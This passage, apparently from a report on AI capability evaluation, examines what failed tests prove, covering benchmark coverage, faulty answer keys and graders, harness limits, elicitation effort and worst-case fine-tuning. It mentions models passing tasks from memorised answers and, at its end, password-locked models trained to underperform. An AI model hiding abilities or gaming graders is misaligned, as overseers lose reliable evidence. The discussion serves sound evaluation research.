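With $c = 10$, the 0.57% bound becomes 5.7%. In the Swahili example, $c$ would have to be 990,000. Another assumption limits the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of requests. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) uses the fact that a model's average rates under two distributions can differ by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.05, 520 failures support a bound of about 5.6% on the rate in real use, and a million failures would still leave it at about 5%.

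### How close are benchmarks to real use?

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar set of 400 harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Kaur measured similarity by shared words and by sentence embeddings (lists of numbers from a neural network that places sentences with similar meanings close together). The benchmark prompts had a similarity to one another of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by embeddings, but their similarity to the real queries was 0.057 and 0.055.

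Some of this gap is unavoidable, because prompts that all ask for something harmful will resemble each other more than they resemble questions about recipes and homework, however well someone chose them. Still, the comparison shows that the benchmarks aren't a sample of ordinary use.

Kaur points out that comparing a benchmark's prompts with LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't show how far they are from real attackers' requests, because LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use. An adversarial benchmark could be far from ordinary traffic and close to attack traffic, which is what its designers want. To measure its distance from attack traffic, researchers would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

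If evaluators know how common each kind of request is, they can correct part of the mismatch. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking the share of prompts in each category that a model doesn't refuse and multiplying it by how often real users send such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. After the correction, these figures become roughly 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hateful requests per 100,000 queries. But the correction assumes that the prompts in each category resemble what users send, and it can't be calculated for a category that has no prompts.

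Another approach is to collect prompts from several sources. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) warns that a set made only of polished expert questions will miss important failures. Its test sets combine mostly unedited questions from real users, expert questions about situations users rarely raise, and synthetic prompts that fill the remaining gaps.

### Testing many settings at once

A claim that a model can't do something usually covers many settings, such as different languages or branches of chemistry. Wu and colleagues call each setting an environment and ask how many queries it takes to estimate a model's average performance in each of $m$ environments to within $\epsilon$. If the environments are unrelated, the number grows in proportion to $m/\epsilon^2$, because results in one don't help estimate performance in another. Estimating performance in only the worst environment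 takes no fewer queries, because any of them might be the worst.

If no trial succeeds, an evaluator needs fewer queries than this formula suggests, because the formula also covers success rates near 50%, which are harder to estimate. But the total still grows in proportion to the number of environments. To show that the success rate is below 1% in each of 100 unrelated environments, an evaluator needs 299 trials without a success in each, or 29,900 altogether.

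It grows much more slowly if the environments overlap, because one query can then count towards several. The evaluator draws tasks from a single compromise distribution. For each environment, the evaluator weights each result by how much more common the task is there than in the compromise. The number of queries is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. $V$, the χ²-radius, measures how far the best compromise is from the environment it represents worst. It is zero if the environments are identical and $m-1$ if they share no tasks, in which case nothing is saved. If $V$ stays fixed and $\delta$ is 0.05, going from 10 environments to 1,000 less than doubles the number of queries. Wu and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the $\log m$ factor in general, even one that chooses each query in light of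 earlier results.

All of this concerns averages. Wu and colleagues show that testing from the outside can't, in general, establish a claim that allows no exceptions, because the exceptions could occur on only a few inputs that nobody tries. Knowing something about how the model works can make such a claim testable. For example, a parity function picks certain positions in a string of bits and reports whether the number of ones there is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if an evaluator knows that a model computes *some* parity function, ten random tests will expose a wrong one 99.9% of the time. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model works.

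The results on averages also assume that the evaluator knows every environment in advance. An environment nobody thought of is not tested and has no weight in the average.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Sometimes it is possible to estimate how much a collection is missing. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to do it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. You draw observations at random, sort them into kinds, and ask how likely it is that the next one will be of a kind you haven't seen. This probability is called the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate of it, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it, is the fraction of the sample made up of kinds that appear exactly once:

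$$\hat{M} = \frac{n_1}{n}$$

If an evaluator sorts 200 randomly sampled real attempts to misuse a chatbot by method, and 30 methods appear only once, the estimate is that about 15% (30/200) of future attempts should use a method that isn't in the sample. This is because 30 of the 200 attempts use a method that doesn't appear in the other 199, so a randomly chosen attempt would have had a 15% chance of using a new method if it had arrived last.

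*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) bounds the estimate's error for any underlying distribution, as long as the draws are independent and all come from that distribution. But the estimate doesn't measure how many methods are missing. The 15% could consist of a few dozen methods or many thousands, and any of them could be more dangerous than those in the sample.

Software testers use the same idea with fuzzers, programs that test other software on generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) shows that after a fuzzer has run without finding an error, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the remaining risk. The bound covers only errors within the fuzzer's search space, so it has the same limitation as a bound on test prompts.

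Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a refined version to estimate how much language models know. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, checked the answers against reference sources, and counted how often each theorem came up. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and ChatGPT-4o only 702. But more of ChatGPT-4o's theorems were rare, and its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 compared with 1,064 for ChatGPT-3.5. So even after 600,000 requested answers, a theorem's absence is weak evidence that a model doesn't know it. The totals estimate how many theorems would appear if someone sent the same prompt 100 times as often, although Li and colleagues call them estimates of internal knowledge. A different prompt might produce other theorems.

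The estimate doesn't work for a list of questions that experts wrote, because such a list isn't a random sample of anything. Experts try not to repeat themselves. If each question counts as its own kind, every kind appears once, and the formula gives a missing mass of 100%. If you group the questions by topic instead, the counts mostly show how many questions the editors wanted on each. (WMDP has this problem, and so do label sets of named concepts.)

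A curve that levels off can make a set of questions look more complete than it is. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested models on five wordings of the same harmful requests. On average, one wording revealed 53% of the unsafe behaviour that all five revealed together, and three revealed 85%. The figure has to reach 100% at five wordings because those five define the total, so the curve doesn't show how much more unsafe behaviour other wordings would reveal. The paper therefore treats the curve as a description of these five wordings, which "are not a sample from a defined population".

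Evaluators could get closer to a random sample by asking many experts to list threats independently. They could then count the threats that only one expert mentioned to estimate how much more similar experts would add. This estimate wouldn't cover threats that no such expert would think of.

### Threats that nobody tests for

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for predefined risks, using predefined triggers. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, and two search for unanticipated kinds of failure. Only 72 of the 210 come with a statement of which risks they cover. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a null result applies to a particular threat.

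In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to assess. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned making things up, and 31.2% concerned reliability. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself, or carry out AI research autonomously. A model's score on these benchmarks, high or low, therefore provides no direct evidence about those three abilities. The six benchmarks cover topics such as academic knowledge, common sense, social bias and truthfulness, so the finding doesn't apply to the tests that AI companies run for dangerous capabilities.

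How complete a list of threats has to be depends on who might exploit the gaps. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse, evaluators need to find every threat that malicious people would find, which is demanding but only requires them to match other humans. An AI system acting on its own might find threats that no human would. They suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data could find a biological threat that people had missed.

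### When tests get weaker as the danger grows

Coverage can also thin out gradually, because tests for the most dangerous abilities are the hardest to build. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this mathematically. They place all dangers on one scale and let $r(y)$ be the rate at which the tests detect danger at level $y$. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the model's true level is $y_t$ and the threshold for concern is $y^*$, the probability that the tests miss the crossing is

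$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

In Bova and colleagues' illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. They compare a weaker and a stronger testing programme. When each programme's sensitivity is the same at every level, the weaker one has a chance of just under 10% of still having missed the crossing when AI systems reach level 10. (This fits a detection rate of 0.5, since $e^{-0.5 \times 5}$ is 8%.) They then let the rate drop to 0.1 above level 6, as if nobody had the resources to build harder tests. The weaker programme's chance of a miss rises to 40%, while the stronger programme's is only about 10% because it usually detects the crossing before sensitivity drops. But if the threshold itself lies well inside the poorly tested range, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

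The weaker programme's average delay in detecting a crossing falls after the drop, from 1.5 units of AI progress to 1.27, because the average leaves out crossings the programme never detects. An organization that judged its testing by this average would think the testing had improved.

The numbers are illustrative, and a single scale is a strong simplification, since a model can be good at hacking and poor at biology. The scale is also based on the assumption that AI systems gain less dangerous capabilities before more dangerous ones, which many developers rely on when they test easier tasks in place of dangerous ones.

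### The argument from easier tasks

A precursor capability is one that a model is expected to acquire before a dangerous one. The argument is that a model that fails the easier precursor task will also fail the dangerous task, so training can safely continue until the precursor appears. Barnett and Thiergart note that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which are the companies' rules for handling dangerous capabilities, discuss such a "safety buffer".

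Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify relying on a precursor skill to appear before a dangerous capability. There are no good methods for showing that one capability must come before another, and AI systems learn so differently from people that they might manage the dangerous task without the skill humans would need. Even if the order is right, the dangerous capability may appear before the next evaluation. A third factor, such as a better way of eliciting abilities, may also produce both at once.

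These objections threaten different conclusions. A short gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability, or no gap, is a serious problem for a developer who wants to continue training after a null result. The conclusion about the model just tested still holds, because if the two abilities always arrive together, a model that lacks one lacks the other. That conclusion fails only if the model can do the dangerous task without the precursor.

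The argument is strongest when the precursor is part of the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that a model will probably be able to do basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, although they don't think anyone can rigorously prove such claims at present. The argument may not need proof. Suppose 5% of models with the dangerous ability would fail the precursor test, compared with 80% of models without it. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.80, or about 0.06, which is strong evidence that the ability is absent.

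Precursor tests also need only a few trials, whereas tests for rare successes need hundreds. If a model with the precursor passes 90% of independent trials, it will fail two in a row only 1% of the time.

The 5% is hard to check. To measure it, evaluators would need models that have the dangerous ability, and there are hopefully few of those. They could instead study harmless equivalents, such as how often models that solve hard programming problems fail easy ones. If 30 such models all passed the easy test, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 10%. But models trained on much the same data aren't 30 independent trials, and the rate for programming might not carry over to biology.

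The precursors that are most clearly necessary also tend to be the easiest, and today's leading models already have many of them. These models can program, for example, so a lack of programming skill can't be used to rule out their writing back-doored code. The precursors they still fail are closer in difficulty to the dangerous task, and it's less clear that the task requires them.

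## Could the test have missed a success?

The rule of three takes for granted that whenever a model succeeds, the test records it. Suppose a test records only a fraction $d$ of genuine successes. If the true success rate is $p$, the test will measure $dp$, and $n$ trials without a recorded success give an upper bound of roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{nd}$$

With 520 trials, the upper bound on the model's success rate doubles from about 0.6% to 1.2% if the test catches only half of all successes. It rises to 5.8% if the test catches one in ten. A test that catches none gives no bound, however hard the evaluators tried.

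It also matters whether the grader's errors are random. A grader that randomly misses half of the correct answers will probably still record a success if the model gets several tries. But if the answer key for a question is wrong, a correct answer will be marked wrong no matter how many tries the model gets.

### Wrong answer keys

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Many would take a specialist hours to solve. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong or missing answer scores 0.

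Early on, reviewers rechecked a random subsample, and Epoch AI reported errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final count for June as 135 of the 350 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% in all.

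This undermines an earlier reading of the failures. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled 127 runs of various models on the 290 private problems in the three easier tiers. Together, the runs solved 165 problems, leaving 125 that no model had solved. After allowing for further attempts and a 10% error rate, the paper concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and all of them failed. But 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers were later found to have errors, enough to account for every unsolved problem. The published totals don't show how many of the unsolved problems had errors, and more failed tries couldn't distinguish a hard problem from one with a wrong answer key.

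Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that correcting the errors raised scores across the board and left the rankings similar, but it gives no before-and-after figure for any one model. Childs (2026), in an essay on how graders fail, credits Epoch with a case in which an unchanged model's score rose from about a third to about three-quarters.

That is a surprisingly large jump. A third of 350 is 117 problems, or 58% of the 203 that had no error. If the model did equally well on the corrected problems, its new score would also be about 58%. To reach three-quarters, it would have to solve practically all 135 corrected problems. This is possible, since an AI-assisted review may be best at finding errors in problems that AI can solve. But the software may also have changed, or the results may have varied by chance between runs, so the size of the corrections' effect is less certain than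 its direction.

A test can miss a success when a question is misstated. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch corrected an error in the statement of a public problem in January 2026. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but its author had meant to ask a different one.

### Graders that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and it succeeds only if the new code passes every hidden test. The benchmark dates from 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with unfair tests.

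They missed a lot. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's models, hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of implementation. One problem asks for a program to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A working solution that calls the function something else fails.
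- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that repaired three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% is a share of the problems that o3 struggled with, and it doesn't apply to the other 362. It comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. That is still a lot when the best models score 80.9%, which means they fail about 95 problems. The faulty problems could account for up to 86% of those failures. (OpenAI's summary blames the tests for all 82, but the detailed findings also count poor problem descriptions.)

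A faulty test can also fail a good programmer who hasn't seen the answer and pass a model that has memorised it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't explicitly specified in the description. In its reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro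 is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

Some of the broken tasks have the opposite fault: their tests check so little that incomplete work passes. The engineers named this as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, which leaves roughly a quarter of the tasks with faults that could hide a success.

Models can still pass broken tasks, though. The best models pass 587 tasks (80.3%), but by the engineers' count only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those passes must be on broken tasks. Thin tests explain only about 69 of them. On the rest, models presumably guessed the unstated detail or remembered it. A result on a broken task, whether a pass or a failure, is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability.

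### All-or-nothing scoring

An accurate grader can still miss a great deal of ability if it gives credit only for a complete solution. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model's chance of completing the task is then $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the task | Chance of no successes in 50 such tasks |
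|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 96% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 56% |
| 90% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 36% | practically zero |

A model that gets four steps in five right will more often than not score zero on a 50-task benchmark. The next version might get nine steps in ten right and would almost certainly score above zero, which would look like a new ability. (Real steps aren't independent, and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, so the table exaggerates the effect for such models.)

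Epoch AI used the same probability model to explain why its extra attempts at unsolved problems could establish little. If a problem takes ten steps and GPT-5 gets each right half the time, GPT-5 needs 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. With the 132 attempts it actually had, GPT-5 would fail to solve such a problem 88% of the time.

Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which small language models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that this suddenness often came from the metric. When they scored sums by whether the whole answer was exactly right, performance stayed near zero and then rose sharply as models grew. Performance improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many symbols were wrong.

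Jason Wei, who had led the best-known paper on emergence, answered that for many tasks the strict metric is the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use to them. Both points seem right, but they bear on different claims. Counting exact answers is a good way to measure how often a user would get a correct sum, but a poor way to measure how far the model is from being able to add. For dangerous tasks, partial ability can matter directly, because a person may be able to supply the steps the model gets wrong.

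### Answer formats and refusals

Evaluators usually extract the answer from a model's output with a program called a parser, which requires a certain format. FrontierMath, for example, requires a Python function that takes no parameters, prints nothing, contains no comments and runs within 30 seconds. A model can find the right answer and still lose the point if the grader can't run its submission. Childs cites a case, from Garware and Zisad, in which a strict parser gave an accuracy of zero and a corrected one gave three-quarters on the same outputs.

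On a multiple-choice test with four options, a score far below the 25% expected from guessing points to a problem with the format, or to refusals. But refusals can also produce a score that looks like guessing. Suppose a model would get 80% of 1,000 questions right, but refuses 700 of them. It gets 240 of the remaining 300 right, and if refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 24%.

An evaluator who counts refusals separately can see that the model was right on 80% of the questions it answered. That doesn't establish how it would do on the 700 it refused, which may be the more dangerous ones. Without refusals, its score could be anywhere from 24%, if it got all 700 wrong, to 94%, if it got them all right. The 24% score is a good measure of how often a user gets a correct answer by asking directly, but it is almost no evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

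### Software that withholds what the model needs

The software around a model, often called a harness, determines what the model sees, can do and remembers, and it sometimes breaks. When Epoch AI ran xAI's Grok 4 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 8 of the 48 attempts hit network errors or timeouts, and the graders generally marked such attempts as incorrect. The reported score was 2%, or one right answer. If the model had got those eight right, it would have scored 19%.

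A harness can also hold the model back while working as designed. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. The official harness gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, a record of its moves and its brief notes, but discarded its private reasoning after every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model also produced only a sixth as much output.

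OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later found a larger gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. Those scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap remains when the settings match. At the setting that produced the 62.7%, the model scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At low effort, it scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter.

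ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with those conditions. Many news reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this.

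The Standard harness is a sensible choice for comparing models but a bad basis for claiming that a model can't do something, because a shared restriction can hide the same ability in all of them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and someone would have to rerun it with its reasoning preserved to know how much of that failure was due to the model.

### Validating a grader in both directions

Childs argues that evaluators are much better at catching inflated scores than missed successes, because a suspiciously high score attracts attention while a zero looks like a finding. He learned this after building a grader to measure whether what his research system learned about one process helped it predict another. For about two weeks he believed the grader's result, which was that nothing carried over. Then he noticed that, for a given target, the score was 1.64 whether the source was related, unrelated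 or scrambled. A corrected grader, tried on two air pollutants that disperse in the same way, found about 98% of the achievable transfer. This is one person's account of his own system, but anyone can apply the remedy he borrows from clinical laboratories, which run samples with known contents alongside patients' samples and hold back the patients' results if the known samples come out wrong.

A benchmark's grader must pass known-correct answers and fail known-wrong ones. Neither check is enough alone, since a grader that passes everything would meet the first and one that fails everything would meet the second. Evaluators who only worry about missed successes still need both, because the natural fix for a strict grader is to loosen it, and a loose grader passes wrong answers.

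The choice of known answers matters a great deal. SWE-bench already checks its tests in both directions, because some of them must fail on the original code and pass once the bug is repaired. The problem whose description never mentions the `get_annotation` function passes this check because the official repair uses the name that the tests expect. To expose the flaw in those tests, someone who hasn't seen the official repair has to write a different correct one. The known wrong answers should also be plausible, such as a repair that handles only the example in the description.

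By the rule of three, if the grader accepts all of 30 independent correct answers, its miss rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence, so $d$ is at least about 0.9. A null result over 520 trials then gives a bound of about 0.64% instead of 0.58%, although the combined confidence may be as low as 90% because either bound could be wrong. The 30 answers have to come from randomly chosen questions, and they measure only the grader's average miss rate across questions. To detect a wrong answer key for a particular question, someone has to solve that question independently.

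Checking the grader won't reveal faults in the harness. ARC Prize had established that people could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, which shows that the puzzles are fair. But the harness was discarding the models' reasoning between moves, and the human results couldn't reveal this because people could remember their own reasoning from the previous move. To detect such a fault, evaluators need a positive control that goes through the whole test, including the software. Until one has passed, Childs would record a null result as "unknown".

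## How hard must evaluators try, and what if the model holds back?

A capable model can fail a test with sound questions and a correct grader because the evaluators gave it too little help, so a low score may not show the model's limit. With better software, GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities in CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark from 2024, to exploiting 71%. Barnett and Thiergart report that it exploited all of them when given several attempts.

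### What each kind of effort rules out

Elicitation usually starts with the prompt. Evaluators reword the instructions, change the answer format or show the model a few solved examples. A model that fails with one prompt may have misread it. If it fails with many different prompts, misreading becomes an unlikely explanation, though the model may still lack something it needs for the task.

Scaffolding, which is software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and split a long job into parts, can supply some of what is missing. A model that fails a hacking task without scaffolding may have had no way to run its own program. If it fails with scaffolding, the result shows that it couldn't do the task with those particular tools, though others might have worked. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), a fifth scaffold solved a hacking challenge that four others had failed,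 but each had only one try, so luck may explain the difference.

The next step is to allow more attempts and a larger computing budget, because a model that runs out of budget gets the same zero as a model that can't do the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Published evaluations typically allow about 64,000 tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, and a million on FrontierMath. They allowed 5 million and 10 million, respectively, and let the model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. Scores kept rising well past the usual budget on both benchmarks and on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks.

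Newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore underestimate the capabilities of each new generation by more than the last, and two models that both fail at that budget could differ a lot at a larger one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still climbing where the test stops, the remaining failures are weak evidence of how the model would perform with a larger budget. If the curve has flattened, more tokens probably wouldn't help in the same setup, but a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can also flatten it.

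In half of their main runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right. This is a fair test for hacking, since a hacker finds out at once if an exploit works, but it may be less fair for laboratory work, where someone following a procedure may not find out for weeks.

Further training on the task can overcome causes of failure that prompts often can't, such as a strong habit of refusing. A failure after this training rules out more explanations than a failure before it, but a success is harder to interpret because the training may have taught the model something new. This hardly matters to a developer who publishes a model's weights, since attackers can train the model too. But evaluators checking whether unlearning removed some knowledge need to know whether the model still had it or learned it again from the training.

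### Answers that a thousand samples miss

Repeated attempts can fail even when the model has the relevant fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer to the list if none of the samples contained it.

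They then asked how well various scores separate right answers from wrong ones. For each question, knowledge is the fraction of pairs that a score puts in the right order:

$$K = \frac{\text{right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all right–wrong pairs}}$$

Some of the scores use only what an outsider could observe, such as the probability the model gives to an answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The other score comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Ranking the answers by their probability put 3 of the 8 pairs in the right order, ranking them by the probability of "True" put 5 in the right order, and the probe ranked all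 8 correctly.

The probe beat the best observable score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced a correct answer in 1,000 samples.

Luck could account for some of that 9%. Gemma's list for the Volvo question had only four wrong answers, and a random ranking would put a given right answer above all four one time in five. With a hundred wrong answers, luck would explain very little. It's also easier to recognise a supplied answer than to produce it.

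The rule of three still holds here. A thousand failures put the model's rate of producing the answer with that prompt below about 0.3%, and nothing Gekhman and colleagues found contradicts this. Their result undermines the further inference that the knowledge is not in the model. Even someone with the weights and the probe would struggle to use that knowledge, though. Picking the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples. Another prompt might have produced the missing answers, since the study used only one wording of each question.

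### A worst-case test with a stated budget

OpenAI tried to make a null result more informative before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

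The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking challenges with a command line. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it always refused. The trained version scored higher than the human experts' baseline of about 20%, so the original zero was not evidence that the model lacked knowledge of biology.

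Most of the other results were reassuring. OpenAI had rated another of its models, o3, below its "High" risk threshold. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. The two models did about equally well on tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the trained versions didn't reach "High" in either field.

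The hacking results are harder to interpret. Training brought little improvement, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. On five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. A test on which all the models score zero can't show that one is weaker than another. It does suggest that they all fall short of a professional. Wallace and colleagues would expect a professional to break into every network, but they had no human results to confirm this.

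The model would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine can make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably can't. The same failures can therefore rule out using the model for the second kind of attack without ruling out the first.

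Wallace and colleagues also list ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't retrain the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. An attacker with the same budget might try to do better on any of these points. The study directly establishes that OpenAI's researchers, who know these models unusually well, couldn't get further with those methods in 2025.

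### What is a failed attempt worth?

A list of methods shows that evaluators worked hard, but not how often those methods would uncover an ability that a model has. Evaluators can estimate this by running the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the ability, and counting how often it succeeds. They also need to run it on models known to lack the ability, because a lenient grader or too much training can make those models pass too.

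Kaur calls the first rate $q_1$ and the second $q_0$. They replace the two success rates in the formula for a clean record, so $n$ independent failed replications have a likelihood ratio of $\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$. Kaur expresses the weight of the result in bits, each of which halves the odds that the model has the ability.

| $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Failed replications | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
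|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.07 | 3.91 |

The first row has the rates from Kaur's expert campaign, where one failure divides the odds by nine. If $q_0$ is 0.85 instead, five failures together divide the odds by slightly less than nine. An evaluator who reports only that the method succeeds on 90% of capable models has left out $q_0$, which readers also need to judge how much a failure matters.

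Kaur attributes this to the gap between the two rates, which is roughly right for these examples. But the formula depends on the ratio of the two failure rates, which can matter a lot when $q_1$ is close to 1. In the last row, the gap is only 0.14, yet one failure is stronger evidence of incapability than in the first row, where the gap is 0.8. A procedure that almost never misses a real capability gives an informative null result even if it often raises false alarms. A success in the last row would be almost worthless as evidence of capability, since an incapable model would succeed 85% of the time.

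Testing only a few controls gives a rough estimate of $q_1$. If the procedure succeeds on nine out of ten controls, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is about 61%, and at that rate the likelihood ratio in the first row would be 0.44 instead of 0.11. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls, but almost no laboratories report a detection rate.

A later model's success can sometimes serve as a control for earlier failures. McFadyen and colleagues mention that a 2026 version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. This shows that the tests can be completed, so impossible tasks don't explain the earlier failures. We still don't know how often the tests would detect a model that is only just capable.

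### Models built to hide an ability

Researchers make their own controls to test methods for finding abilities that a model might be concealing. They train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They include the password to confirm that the model has the ability, then omit it to see which methods bring the ability out.

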